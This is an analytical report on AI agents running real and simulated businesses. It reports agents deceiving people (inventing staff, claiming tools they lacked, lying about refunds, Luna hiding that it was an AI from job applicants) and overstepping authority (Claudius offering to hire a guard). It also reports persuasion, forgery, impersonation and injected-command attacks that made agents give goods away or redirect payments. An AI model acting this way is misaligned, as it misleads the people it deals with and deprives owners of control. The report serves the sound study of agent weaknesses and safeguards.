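A simple change in scaffolding seems to have made costly pricing errors much less common, which is fairly good evidence for the immaturity reading, at least for errors of this kind. But people at Anthropic and Andon Labs first had to notice the mistake and decide what Claudius should check, so such a procedure offers little protection against mistakes nobody has foreseen.

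### Onions and a security guard

The procedures did not cover two bad plans from the second phase. In one, a product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Cash objected. Cash researched two suppliers, found a wholesale price of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total.

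Under Cash's terms, the engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. The shop would owe the engineer $60 if onions cost $0.80 by then, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if they cost $0.50. The shop would not handle the onions or charge a fee. If $0.65 was a fair guess at the January price, the shop would take on risk and earn nothing on average. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and suggested using it for other bulk goods.

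Another employee then pointed out that the contract would break the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, and Cash cancelled it. Anthropic also describes the contract as illegal, but the law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2024) under *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts*, only bans contracts for the future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", with a fine of up to $5,000. A board of trade is roughly an organised exchange, so the ban does not obviously cover a private agreement in an office chat, although other rules on financial contracts might still apply.

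The commercial mistake is clearer than the legal one. Few human shopkeepers would know about the Onion Futures Act either, but most would wonder why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions. All the relevant facts were available online or in the conversation, so distance from the office does not explain the failure. Adding a second agent did not help. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many of the same blind spots.

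The other plan began when an employee reported seeing several people take items from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to become, in effect, its security officer.

This was well below California's 2025 minimum wage, which was $16.50 an hour according to the human resources association SHRM (2025). The City of San Francisco's *Historical San Francisco Minimum Wage Rates* (2026) lists a higher city rate of $18.67 until the end of June and $19.18 after that. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. When another employee raised both problems, it backed down and said the chief executive would have to approve the idea anyway.

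Even at $10 an hour, the plan made little financial sense. A guard working eight hours a day would cost $80, and to cover that, the guard would have to prevent the theft of about 27 cans of Coke Zero a day at the first phase's price of $3.00. Asking someone to count the stock and compare it with the payments would have been a cheaper first step.

Claudius's physical absence explains part of this case. A shopkeeper in the room might recognise the people taking the drinks or move the refrigerator to a busier spot, while Claudius had only a secondhand report. But distance has little to do with the low wage or the lack of authority. Claudius could have looked up what wage to offer and asked Andon Labs what it was authorised to do.

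Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support, including help with physical work and with getting out of awkward agreements with customers.

### The shop since 2025

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a later test, a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents interviewed the employees first and then negotiated without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the real goods afterwards.

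Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it assigned some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. Sellers instructed to bargain aggressively set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices.

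This result favours better models over tougher prompts, but it does not contradict what Anthropic learned from the shop. Telling an agent to bargain hard changes its manner without giving it the information it would get from looking up a cost. The market was also friendlier than the shop, because the volunteers were colleagues and agents handled both sides of every deal. One agent still bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes and did not always produce much detail.

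The shop was still running in mid-2026, on a newer Sonnet model. Backlund told *Latent Space* that Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it had less need for a strict supervisor. Cash was now working on new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. One of the podcast's hosts described the shop as profitable, and the founders did not disagree.

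Petersson went further in an interview with *Fortune*, where Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. His company, Andon Labs, sells the idea of AI-run businesses, so this claim needs outside support. The timing is also doubtful, because six months after the shop opened in early 2025 would be around August, when Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. The claim fits better if he was counting from the middle of 2025, since the weekly results had improved by December.

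The agents had also gained more control over spending. By June 2026 they could buy goods from Amazon by operating a computer themselves, which led to a new kind of mistake. Backlund described a case in which Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time, so it completed the order and reported the purchase just below Cash's instruction.

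## Why do customers succeed in talking agents into giving goods away?

Claudius sold metal cubes below cost because of poor research, but that doesn't explain why it gave one away. Anthropic reports that in the first phase, employees used Slack to talk Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes. Claudius then let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

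### A discount for almost every customer

Claudius offered Anthropic's employees 25% off. When one of them remarked that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Such a policy can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose an item costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, earning $2 at full price. A 25% discount lowers the price to $7.50, so the shop loses 50 cents on each discounted sale. If 99 of 100 customers get the discount, the shop loses $49.50 on them and earns $2 on the last one, for a total loss of $47.50. It would have earned $200 by selling all 100 at full price. Giving an item away loses $8, which takes four full-price sales to earn back.

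Andon Labs saw the same pattern across its seven office machines. Its safety report calls all its agents "very sycophantic", meaning that they went much too far to please users, and says they gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it. The agent that sold $50 of store credit for $1 was running a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A second customer asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first offered $1,000 of credit, but agreed to $50,000 after the customer corrected its arithmetic. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit.

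Andon Labs reports a loss of $49,000, although this was store credit and the agent later cancelled the Happy Hour orders. It cancelled them only after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable. The agent then estimated that it had sold about $493,345 worth of goods, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $40, and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It could evidently do this calculation, but had not done it before agreeing to the sales. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped, whether staff or a well-meaning customer did so.

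### The supervising agent

Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent in Anthropic's second phase, was meant to provide that kind of reminder constantly. In Latent Space's *Reality*, Petersson says he and his colleagues prompted Cash very strongly to put profit first. Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed Cash's approval and that no item could sell at a margin below 50%.

Anthropic reports that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On the invented $10 item, a 25% discount gives up $2.50 of revenue and a full refund gives up $10, so one extra refund cancels the savings from four avoided discounts. Some of the refunds were probably fair, for instance when an order never came, but Anthropic does not separate these from refunds that customers won by persuasion.

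Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Anthropic attributes part of the later improvement to better prompts, which helped Claudius stop giving unwise discounts.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so a story that persuaded one was likely to persuade the other. Suppose Claudius wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. Adding a second checker with the same error rate would cut that to 1% if its errors were unrelated to Claudius's, but the figure would stay at 10% if it fell for exactly the same stories. With Cash as the second checker, the figure would be somewhere between 1% and 10%.

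Conversation between the two agents made this worse. Backlund told Latent Space that Cash was strict at first, but Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would make an exception. They usually ended up agreeing. Petersson hypothesizes that both were still helpful assistants underneath. As they talked for hours, their own messages filled the context window and crowded out outside information, and the agents fell back on their trained habits. They sometimes talked all night, and the messages drifted into "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed the prompts.

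A supervisor running on a different model might have had different blind spots. A simpler safeguard would be a checkout program that rejects any price below cost, because persuasion has no effect on a fixed rule. It would have blocked the Happy Hour sales but not refunds, which are sometimes justified.

### The vote for a chief executive

Claudius also nearly gave Cash's job as chief executive to an employee. Before Cash started, Claudius held a vote among the employees on what to call the new agent. In Anthropic's account, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence. Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the post.

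In Petersson's slightly different account, the employee himself persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, then got his friends to vote for him. He resigned the next day. Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

Another employee claimed that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had told him all 164,000 Apple employees supported his suggestion. Petersson says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview about the 2025 trials, that Claudius added 164,000 votes for it. A poll that counts one vote per account would have prevented this.

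The vote could have led to free snacks, though it didn't. Cash was supposed to approve all financial decisions, so a customer who held Cash's post could have approved discounts for himself and his friends.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees tired of testing Claudius, so the company offered the agent to journalists. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the resulting trial at *The Wall Street Journal*, which began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. The machine had no sensors or locks, and customers paid on an honour system. Stern stocked it herself and logged its contents, according to her article as republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

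The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules strictly when only a few people were in the Slack channel. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to adopt a fictional identity, and it then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist cited a nonexistent company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and all prices fell to zero.

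The same week, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. Stern returned the PlayStation, which may be why the article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.

After a week, the newsroom received the second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Cash as supervisor. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for price cuts and special orders. Then the reporter who had invented the fictional identity returned with forged company papers, according to which the board had suspended Cash's powers of approval and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, who accepted this after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

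The second version held out longer against ordinary requests, but it still gave in to a determined customer. Its supervisor, Cash, was little help because the forgery was aimed at Cash's own authority and Cash relied on Claudius to report what was happening. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals and rules because its context window had filled up. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than Anthropic's public versions of Claude, so a public version might have done better.

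### Training to be helpful

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, and writes that the agents made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Developers usually train chat models on judgements about which replies are better, and replies that give users what they want tend to be rated well. With an ordinary chatbot, the person typing is usually the person the model is supposed to serve. An agent running a shop works for the owner, who is rarely in the conversation, while customers ask for favours all day. A habit of satisfying whoever is typing will therefore work against the owner.

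The best evidence for this explanation is that agents also invented things to please customers. Andon Labs reports that nearly all the deception it found was of this kind. Petersson, posing as a worried customer, asked an agent running on the small model gpt-oss-20b who made sure its prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team that did not exist and, when he asked for names, made up four. Another agent, running on GPT-5, insisted that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts when it had none. Both agents ran on OpenAI models, so the habit is not limited to Anthropic's models.

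Helpfulness training may not fully explain these failures. Neither company has compared two versions of a model that differ only in how much of that training they received. One agent also did not accept a $100 offer for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, though accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. Some failures, like this one, look more like poor judgement than excessive helpfulness.

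Training can also make models firm. Claudius refused requests for dangerous instructions from the start but gave in on prices. Developers work hard to make models refuse harmful requests, and they had no comparable reason to train Claude to protect a shop's profit margins. Anthropic suggests that it might eventually use reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions during training, to teach models to run businesses. If concessions then fell sharply while general ability stayed the same, that would strongly support the view that the concessions come from how models are trained.

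### Unverified authority and repeated attempts

An office agent knows people only through names, messages and files, all of which customers can fake. This helps explain why Claudius believed the forged board papers, which a wish to please does not explain. At one of Andon Labs' sites, customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only the display name, so it had almost no way to tell the two accounts apart. No order went through, because a human still had to approve purchases.

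Andon Labs classes this as a scaffolding failure that foresight would easily have prevented. Showing the agent a unique account number would have been enough. The invented company rule in the newsroom would have been harder to prevent, since it came from a real colleague using his own account. A human attendant might have gone to ask a manager. Claudius could not do that, but at least at Anthropic, its instructions said it could ask Andon Labs questions for free. Working remotely made it harder for the agent to check claims, but in cases like the vote, it also failed to use the checks it had.

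Customers can also keep trying. A failed attempt takes a minute of typing, and one success can get them a free PlayStation. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses all of 50 attempts is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that it gives in at least once is about 92%. The table shows this chance for other cases.

| Attempts refused | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
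|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Andon Labs reports that each of its sites usually faced several attempts a day to trick the agent. At two a day, a shop would face 50 attempts in less than a month. One customer's success can also help others, as when other customers used Claudius's discount codes to lower their own prices.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the agent or the customer. An agent that sees through a story once will probably see through it again. But customers learn which stories fail, and they can keep adding to one that seems to be working. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages, though one customer got free chips by claiming to be poor and to have lost their food stamps. Backlund said Claude always came to believe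 a story that someone built up over ten messages or more.

Customers at an ordinary shop might try less hard to get free goods. Petersson thought that if customers did not know an AI was running a machine, conditions would be closer to the simulation than to an AI company's office. Backlund thought people would try to fool any agent they could chat with. Both could be right, and if so, a shop could avoid much of the problem by not offering a chat window.

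### Experiments with agents as buyers and sellers

In an office trial, it is hard to separate the model's weaknesses from the skill of its customers. Controlled experiments do this better. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or contractors. The buying agents had to maximise their customers' utility, defined as:

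Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. A meal that costs $20 on average is worth $40 to the customer, so buying it for $20 gives a utility of $20. If the agent pays $20 for a meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the utility is −$20.

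In one experiment, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or commands disguised as instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected, GPT-4.1 resisted well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and the disguised commands often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

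Sonnet 4.5 was also the model that accepted the forged board papers in the newsroom. The most likely reason for the difference is that the experiment used fixed text, while the reporter could read the agent's replies and adapt. A model that resists a single deceptive message may still give in to someone who has several days to persuade it.

Every model Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues infer that the agents accepted the first adequate offer without really comparing it with others. This weakness differs from a tendency to please, but it could have similar effects in a shop. If the customer makes the first workable proposal and the agent accepts it, the terms will tend to suit the customer.

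In one of the restaurant markets, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers from them.

In Anthropic's employee market, which traded real goods, Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than the weaker Haiku 4.5. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, for example, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Yet participants hardly noticed such differences. Anthropic reports that they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results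 with Haiku. An owner who checks only whether deals seem fair could miss a steady loss from small concessions.

### Do the 2026 models concede less?

Some evidence suggests that newer agents are harder to fool. In the test with about 25 *Fortune* journalists, an editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and claimed official approval for a request. Lichtenberg reports that the agent, Vendo, rejected it. Six months earlier, forged papers had brought down the newsroom shop. But this was a single letter, and even the 2025 agents usually resisted short tricks. Vendo also refused to supply firearms and marijuana, but those refusals are weak evidence that it would resist requests for discounts.

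Petersson also told Latent Space that newer models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning, behave less like assistants. He and Backlund have watched these agents longer than almost anyone, but they gave no counts of concessions by older and newer models.

In simulations, some newer models have the opposite fault of withholding refunds. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 considered the risk of bad reviews but withheld the $3.50 refund because "every dollar matters". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, also lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 did not. Language models can therefore refuse customers' requests. However, these models were instructed to maximise money, and no simulated customer spent 140 messages trying to persuade them.

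Repeating the newsroom test with a 2026 model would be more informative. The test would need to run for several weeks with dozens of customers and record every attempt, successful or not, because a count of free snacks does not include the agent's refusals.

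## What happened when agents were given a store, a café and human staff?

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco, run by an agent named Luna, and a café in Stockholm, run by an agent named Mona. Unlike an office shop, both businesses needed a lease, opening hours and a staff rota. Both agents had employees on site who could check a shelf, answer a question or point out a mistake.

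### Setting up the shop

Stan reports that Luna started with $100,000 and the task of opening a profitable shop. The shop was on Union Street in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco. According to the lab's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

Luna decided on a lifestyle boutique for people who want to slow down. Andon Market's website praises analog things that last a lifetime, offers visitors free coffee and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Luna also designed the logo, commissioned a mural, set the opening hours and ordered candles, art prints, games and books. Several of the books were about AI, including Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

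In *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German article from September 2026, Schäfer describes how Luna works. Luna is prompted to work around the clock and make decisions on its own initiative. It and its sub-agents have access to the bank account, email, bookkeeping, security cameras and the internet. Employees mostly write to it on Slack, and customers can talk to it by picking up a blue telephone receiver in the shop.

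Petersson told *USA Today* that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, which humans had to sign. Moneywise repeated the remark but added that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. So although Luna chose the stock, people could have stopped a large order.

Thirteen days after the opening, Luna published its own account of the business, Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*. Luna reported growing revenue, a book club and consignment deals with local artists, under which a shop typically pays for an item only once it sells. It also complained about suppliers who stopped replying and tools that did not work. An agent's review of its own performance is poor evidence of success, but Schäfer reports that by September the shop offered craft evenings, and local artists and traders were selling tea, ceramics and children's books there on terms Luna had negotiated.

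Selling goods on consignment was probably Luna's best commercial idea, because they use up no cash and customers cannot easily find them elsewhere. Luna ordered much of the remaining stock from Amazon, where customers could buy it themselves.

### Did the applicants know?

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone or with its camera off. It did not always tell them it was an AI. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, Luna withheld this when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring.

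Luna's hires included Felix Johnson, whom later articles call Felix Carson. He told *USA Today* that he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment. After the interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised", Moneywise reports. He evidently learned at some point that Luna was an AI, but his remarks do not show whether Luna told him before he had spent time applying.

The office agents mostly invented things to please customers, but Luna was trying to fill a vacancy when it withheld a fact that applicants would want to know. This looks more like what the Vending-Bench agents did when they misled suppliers to get a better price than like a habit of pleasing people, although keeping quiet is milder than lying. A simple remedy could be for Andon Labs to require Luna to identify itself as an AI at the start of every interview, much as Anthropic required Claudius to look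 up costs before quoting a price.

### Candles, schedules and price tags

A *New York Times* reporter who visited in mid-April found empty front windows and no sign outside. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which republished the article, lists two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles "in all shapes, sizes and smells". Luna may have forgotten earlier candle orders or overestimated demand. Either mistake would leave the same surplus, and telling them apart would require the record of what Luna read before each order.

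The staff schedule went wrong the day after the grand opening. Luna had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in, according to Claw Times, a little-known site relaying a report by *Business Insider*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions scheduling problems and large unnecessary orders. Luna told KTVU that it could turn a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and the shop had still not made a profit in August, more than four months after it opened.

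Luna originally told employees not to use price tags. Customers were supposed to pick up the telephone and ask it for each price. Schäfer reports that the employees eventually ignored this instruction and labelled the goods, but Luna still set the prices. Some of its prices were strange. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes' *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, although a label underneath gave the regular price as $25.

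Luna could have avoided both mistakes without being in the shop. It is easy to foresee that a phone call for every price would be inconvenient, and Luna could have looked up the book online. A customer who sees both prices on one cover may also start to doubt the shop's other prices.

Luna could see some of the shop through its security cameras. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour and responded by tightening the phone rules in the employee handbook. Petersson said this felt "dystopian". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that Luna also kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking Carson to remove it.

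A manager in the room would have touched the cover once and left it alone. Luna could see the floor through the camera but couldn't test what it saw, and it apparently kept no lasting note of the answer, so more cameras would not have solved either problem.

### Working for an agent

Carson told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to vendors, while he and his colleagues did the physical work. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. When the magazine's reporter spoke to him about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

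He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off. But by September, Luna had not obtained a permit for the awning and shop sign, and Carson thought a human would have dealt with it long ago, according to Schäfer. The shop probably lost some business because passers-by had little to tell them what was inside.

Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". His main worry was that Luna was not running the shop profitably. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that employees called working for an AI boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". Luna had hired only three people before the summer, so these views could come from one or two of them. The two direct interviews deserve more weight than the unattributed quotations, though someone who dislikes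 the job may be less willing to talk to a visiting reporter.

On a typical day, Carson decided which of Luna's instructions made sense. This protected the shop from some errors, so a smoothly run shop is weaker evidence of Luna's ability than it might seem.

### The dismissal

In mid-August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the researchers describe this as the first known case of a large language model deciding to fire someone.

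Luna wrote an employee handbook, including an attendance policy, around the time the shop opened. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the lab as saying that the handbook then "disappeared from Luna's memory". One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which could leave the shop closed for hours.

Stan reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no contractual action. 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Time* article, reports that, according to other members of staff, Luna had also told employees not to worry too much about being late. It gives Petersson's explanation that the agent's limited working memory kept it from noticing the pattern.

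According to Barmann, the same worker also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved the request and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" before a second trip because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs eventually intervened by asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the handbook and recognised the repeated lateness, but first recommended a formal talk or a written warning. Luna recommended dismissal after a member of the lab's team replied that they had already had formal conversations with the worker in person, without success.

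Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation to dismiss the worker for lateness and carried it out in July. Luna had advised that someone tell the worker in a conversation, since it could not do so face to face. The lab thought Luna then moved too fast in finding a replacement. The candidate it recommended was possibly underqualified and had missed the first scheduled interview, which made them an odd choice to replace someone dismissed for lateness.

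The case is weak evidence that an agent left alone would fire anyone. Andon Labs chose when to raise the matter, told Luna where to look, asked a question that pointed towards dismissal and supplied the fact that changed Luna's recommendation. The company acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge from us", Pirate Wires reports. According to Ynetnews, the company says people step in only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Tolerating lateness is neither, so the lab went further here than its own rule suggests.

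The case is better evidence of how different weaknesses combine. Losing the handbook explains why Luna did not apply its own policy, but not why it kept giving warnings about lateness for months, which looks like excessive leniency. Luna's preference for a written warning is easier to defend because it had no information about the in-person conversations. Many human managers with the same facts would have chosen the same step.

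Luna reacted quickly to the phone, changing the rules after seeing it in a single image. The lateness was far more harmful, but to see it as a pattern Luna had to connect 17 events spread over many weeks. An agent with this weakness may be strict about small problems it has just seen and lenient about serious ones that build up slowly.

Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. But he does not expect agents to remain so patient. Barmann quotes him as saying that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that this could create a future people would not want to live in. If he is right, Luna was lenient because of how Anthropic trained one generation of models, and a newer model in the same job might be too harsh.

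### Mona's café

Mona secured suppliers, permits and baristas to get the Stockholm café running. Business Today reports that it also managed the accounts, and Fortune (2026) reports that it advertised the jobs and screened the résumés itself. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Petersson.

These tasks suit a language model because permits and job offers consist mostly of documents, and the people who handle them reply in writing and say what is missing. The tasks can still go wrong, as Luna's trouble with its sign permit shows.

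One of Mona's applications did depend on the location. To get permission for outdoor seating, Mona sent the Swedish police a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of a post by the programmer Simon Willison, treats this as a more serious problem than the café's strange orders. The café's owners pay for unwanted eggs, but the sketch took up the time of officials who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Mona could have asked a barista to photograph and measure the pavement.

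The strange orders began in the first week. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), the baristas explained after the purchase of the 120 eggs that they couldn't cook them without a stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode.

Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The café also received 6,000 napkins, nine litres of coconut milk and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the unwanted goods on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

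Missing local knowledge may not fully explain the mistake with the eggs. By the time of the conversation about the oven, if not earlier, Mona had the information that the kitchen had a high-speed oven. It lacked either the information that there was no stove or the habit of checking before it ordered. Its second suggestion failed for a more general reason, since an egg is as likely to explode in such an oven in any kitchen.

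Mona's choice of canned tomatoes had even less to do with Stockholm. Mona correctly identified a problem with spoilage and found a product that keeps for years, but it ignored that the tomatoes were for sandwiches. Anyone could have spotted this mistake without visiting the café. Smaller, more frequent deliveries of fresh tomatoes would have been the obvious alternative.

### Sorting the mistakes

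The errors at the two businesses fall into three groups, though some belong in more than one. An agent may lack a fact about the place, lose one it had, or have the facts and still make a poor commercial choice. The table gives the most likely cause of each error and something that might have prevented it.

| Mistake | Most likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch of an unseen street | Local knowledge | Photographs and measurements from staff |
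| Electrical cover taken for a coaster | Local knowledge, then memory | A lasting note after the first answer |
| Eggs for a café without a stove | Local knowledge, then judgement | An equipment list, or a question to the baristas |
| 3,000 gloves | Probably memory | A record of stock and open orders |
| Unused attendance policy | Memory, then leniency | A monthly check of attendance against the handbook |
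| Surplus candles | Memory or judgement | Sales figures beside every new order |
| Canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Judgement | Approval by someone who makes the sandwiches |
| No price tags, and a $25 book for $48 | Judgement | A comparison with how other shops sell |

A memory failure is the best explanation for the gloves, given Hanna Petersson's suspicion that Mona had lost track of its earlier orders. The lab has not published what information the agent had when it made most of the other mistakes, so their causes are inferred from the outcomes.

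Distance from the premises clearly contributed to only three of the eight failures in the table. In all three, someone on site knew the answer and could have given it in a minute. The agents could have asked but did not do so in time, so these failures look easier to fix than they would if they came from a fixed limit. A supporter of the situated-limit reading could reply that an agent has to suspect a problem before it can ask about it, while a person standing in the kitchen would see that there was no stove.

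The baristas' corrections support both sides. They show that staff can pass local knowledge to a distant agent in an ordinary message, but the baristas sent the message about the eggs after the eggs had arrived.

### Sales, costs and the bank balance

Business Today accurately described Mona's café in April as an actual business with actual customers. The café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of about $21,000, according to Associated Press figures published by Daily Sabah.

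The café could have been full and still running out of money, because sales count only what customers pay, while the bank balance also reflects what the café buys. Mona had spent at least $16,000, or nearly $22,000 if the sales revenue went into the same account. Some of this was probably the one-time cost of opening, which would make the first weeks look worse than a normal month. The eggs and tomatoes can explain only a small part of the spending. To survive on its own, the café would have needed its later costs to fall well below its sales.

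The café was apparently still operating in June, when Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) described it in the present tense as looking like any other coffee shop from the outside.

Andon Labs shows more recent figures for the San Francisco shop on its website and on a screen in the shop. The balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months, according to 凤凰网, and Schäfer reports just under $62,000 in September. The shop had sold about 800 products for roughly $25,000. Computing power for Luna alone had cost around $26,000, so the shop would have lost money even if its goods, rent and staff had been free.

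Ynetnews reports that Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and weak business sense. Judging by the sales figures, tolerance of lateness seems to have mattered much less than he implies. Revenue of $25,000 over four to five months is at most about $210 a day. Even if each of the 17 late arrivals had cost the shop a full day's sales, it would have lost about $3,600, less than a tenth of the fall in the balance. Leniency about other spending may have cost more, but weak sales and expensive computing are enough to explain the lack of profit.

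Not everyone involved treated profit as the main aim. Axios reported the remark "We're not pushing sales" from its April visit, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's instruction to make money. Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. That judgment is harsher than the evidence supports, since the lab has published embarrassing details about Luna's conduct and learned something from them. Still, coverage on the front page of *The New York Times* may make the shop a good investment for its owner despite its $39,000 loss. The publicity also affects the trial by attracting visitors who want to see an AI rather than buy anything, and Luna itself wrote that novelty "brings people in once".

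### Pion

In mid-September, Andon Labs began offering other people the platform it uses to run its own businesses. Slashdot quotes the company describing the product, Pion, as an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". A customer hands a business over to agents that work for long periods and have access to email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure place to run programs.

The description is much more confident than the lab's results justify. Andon Market had not made a profit, and its agent had needed help to find its handbook. The release was more cautious. Andon Labs called Pion a research preview, put interested people on a waiting list and said it wanted to enable many more real-world experiments, in more fields than it could cover alone.

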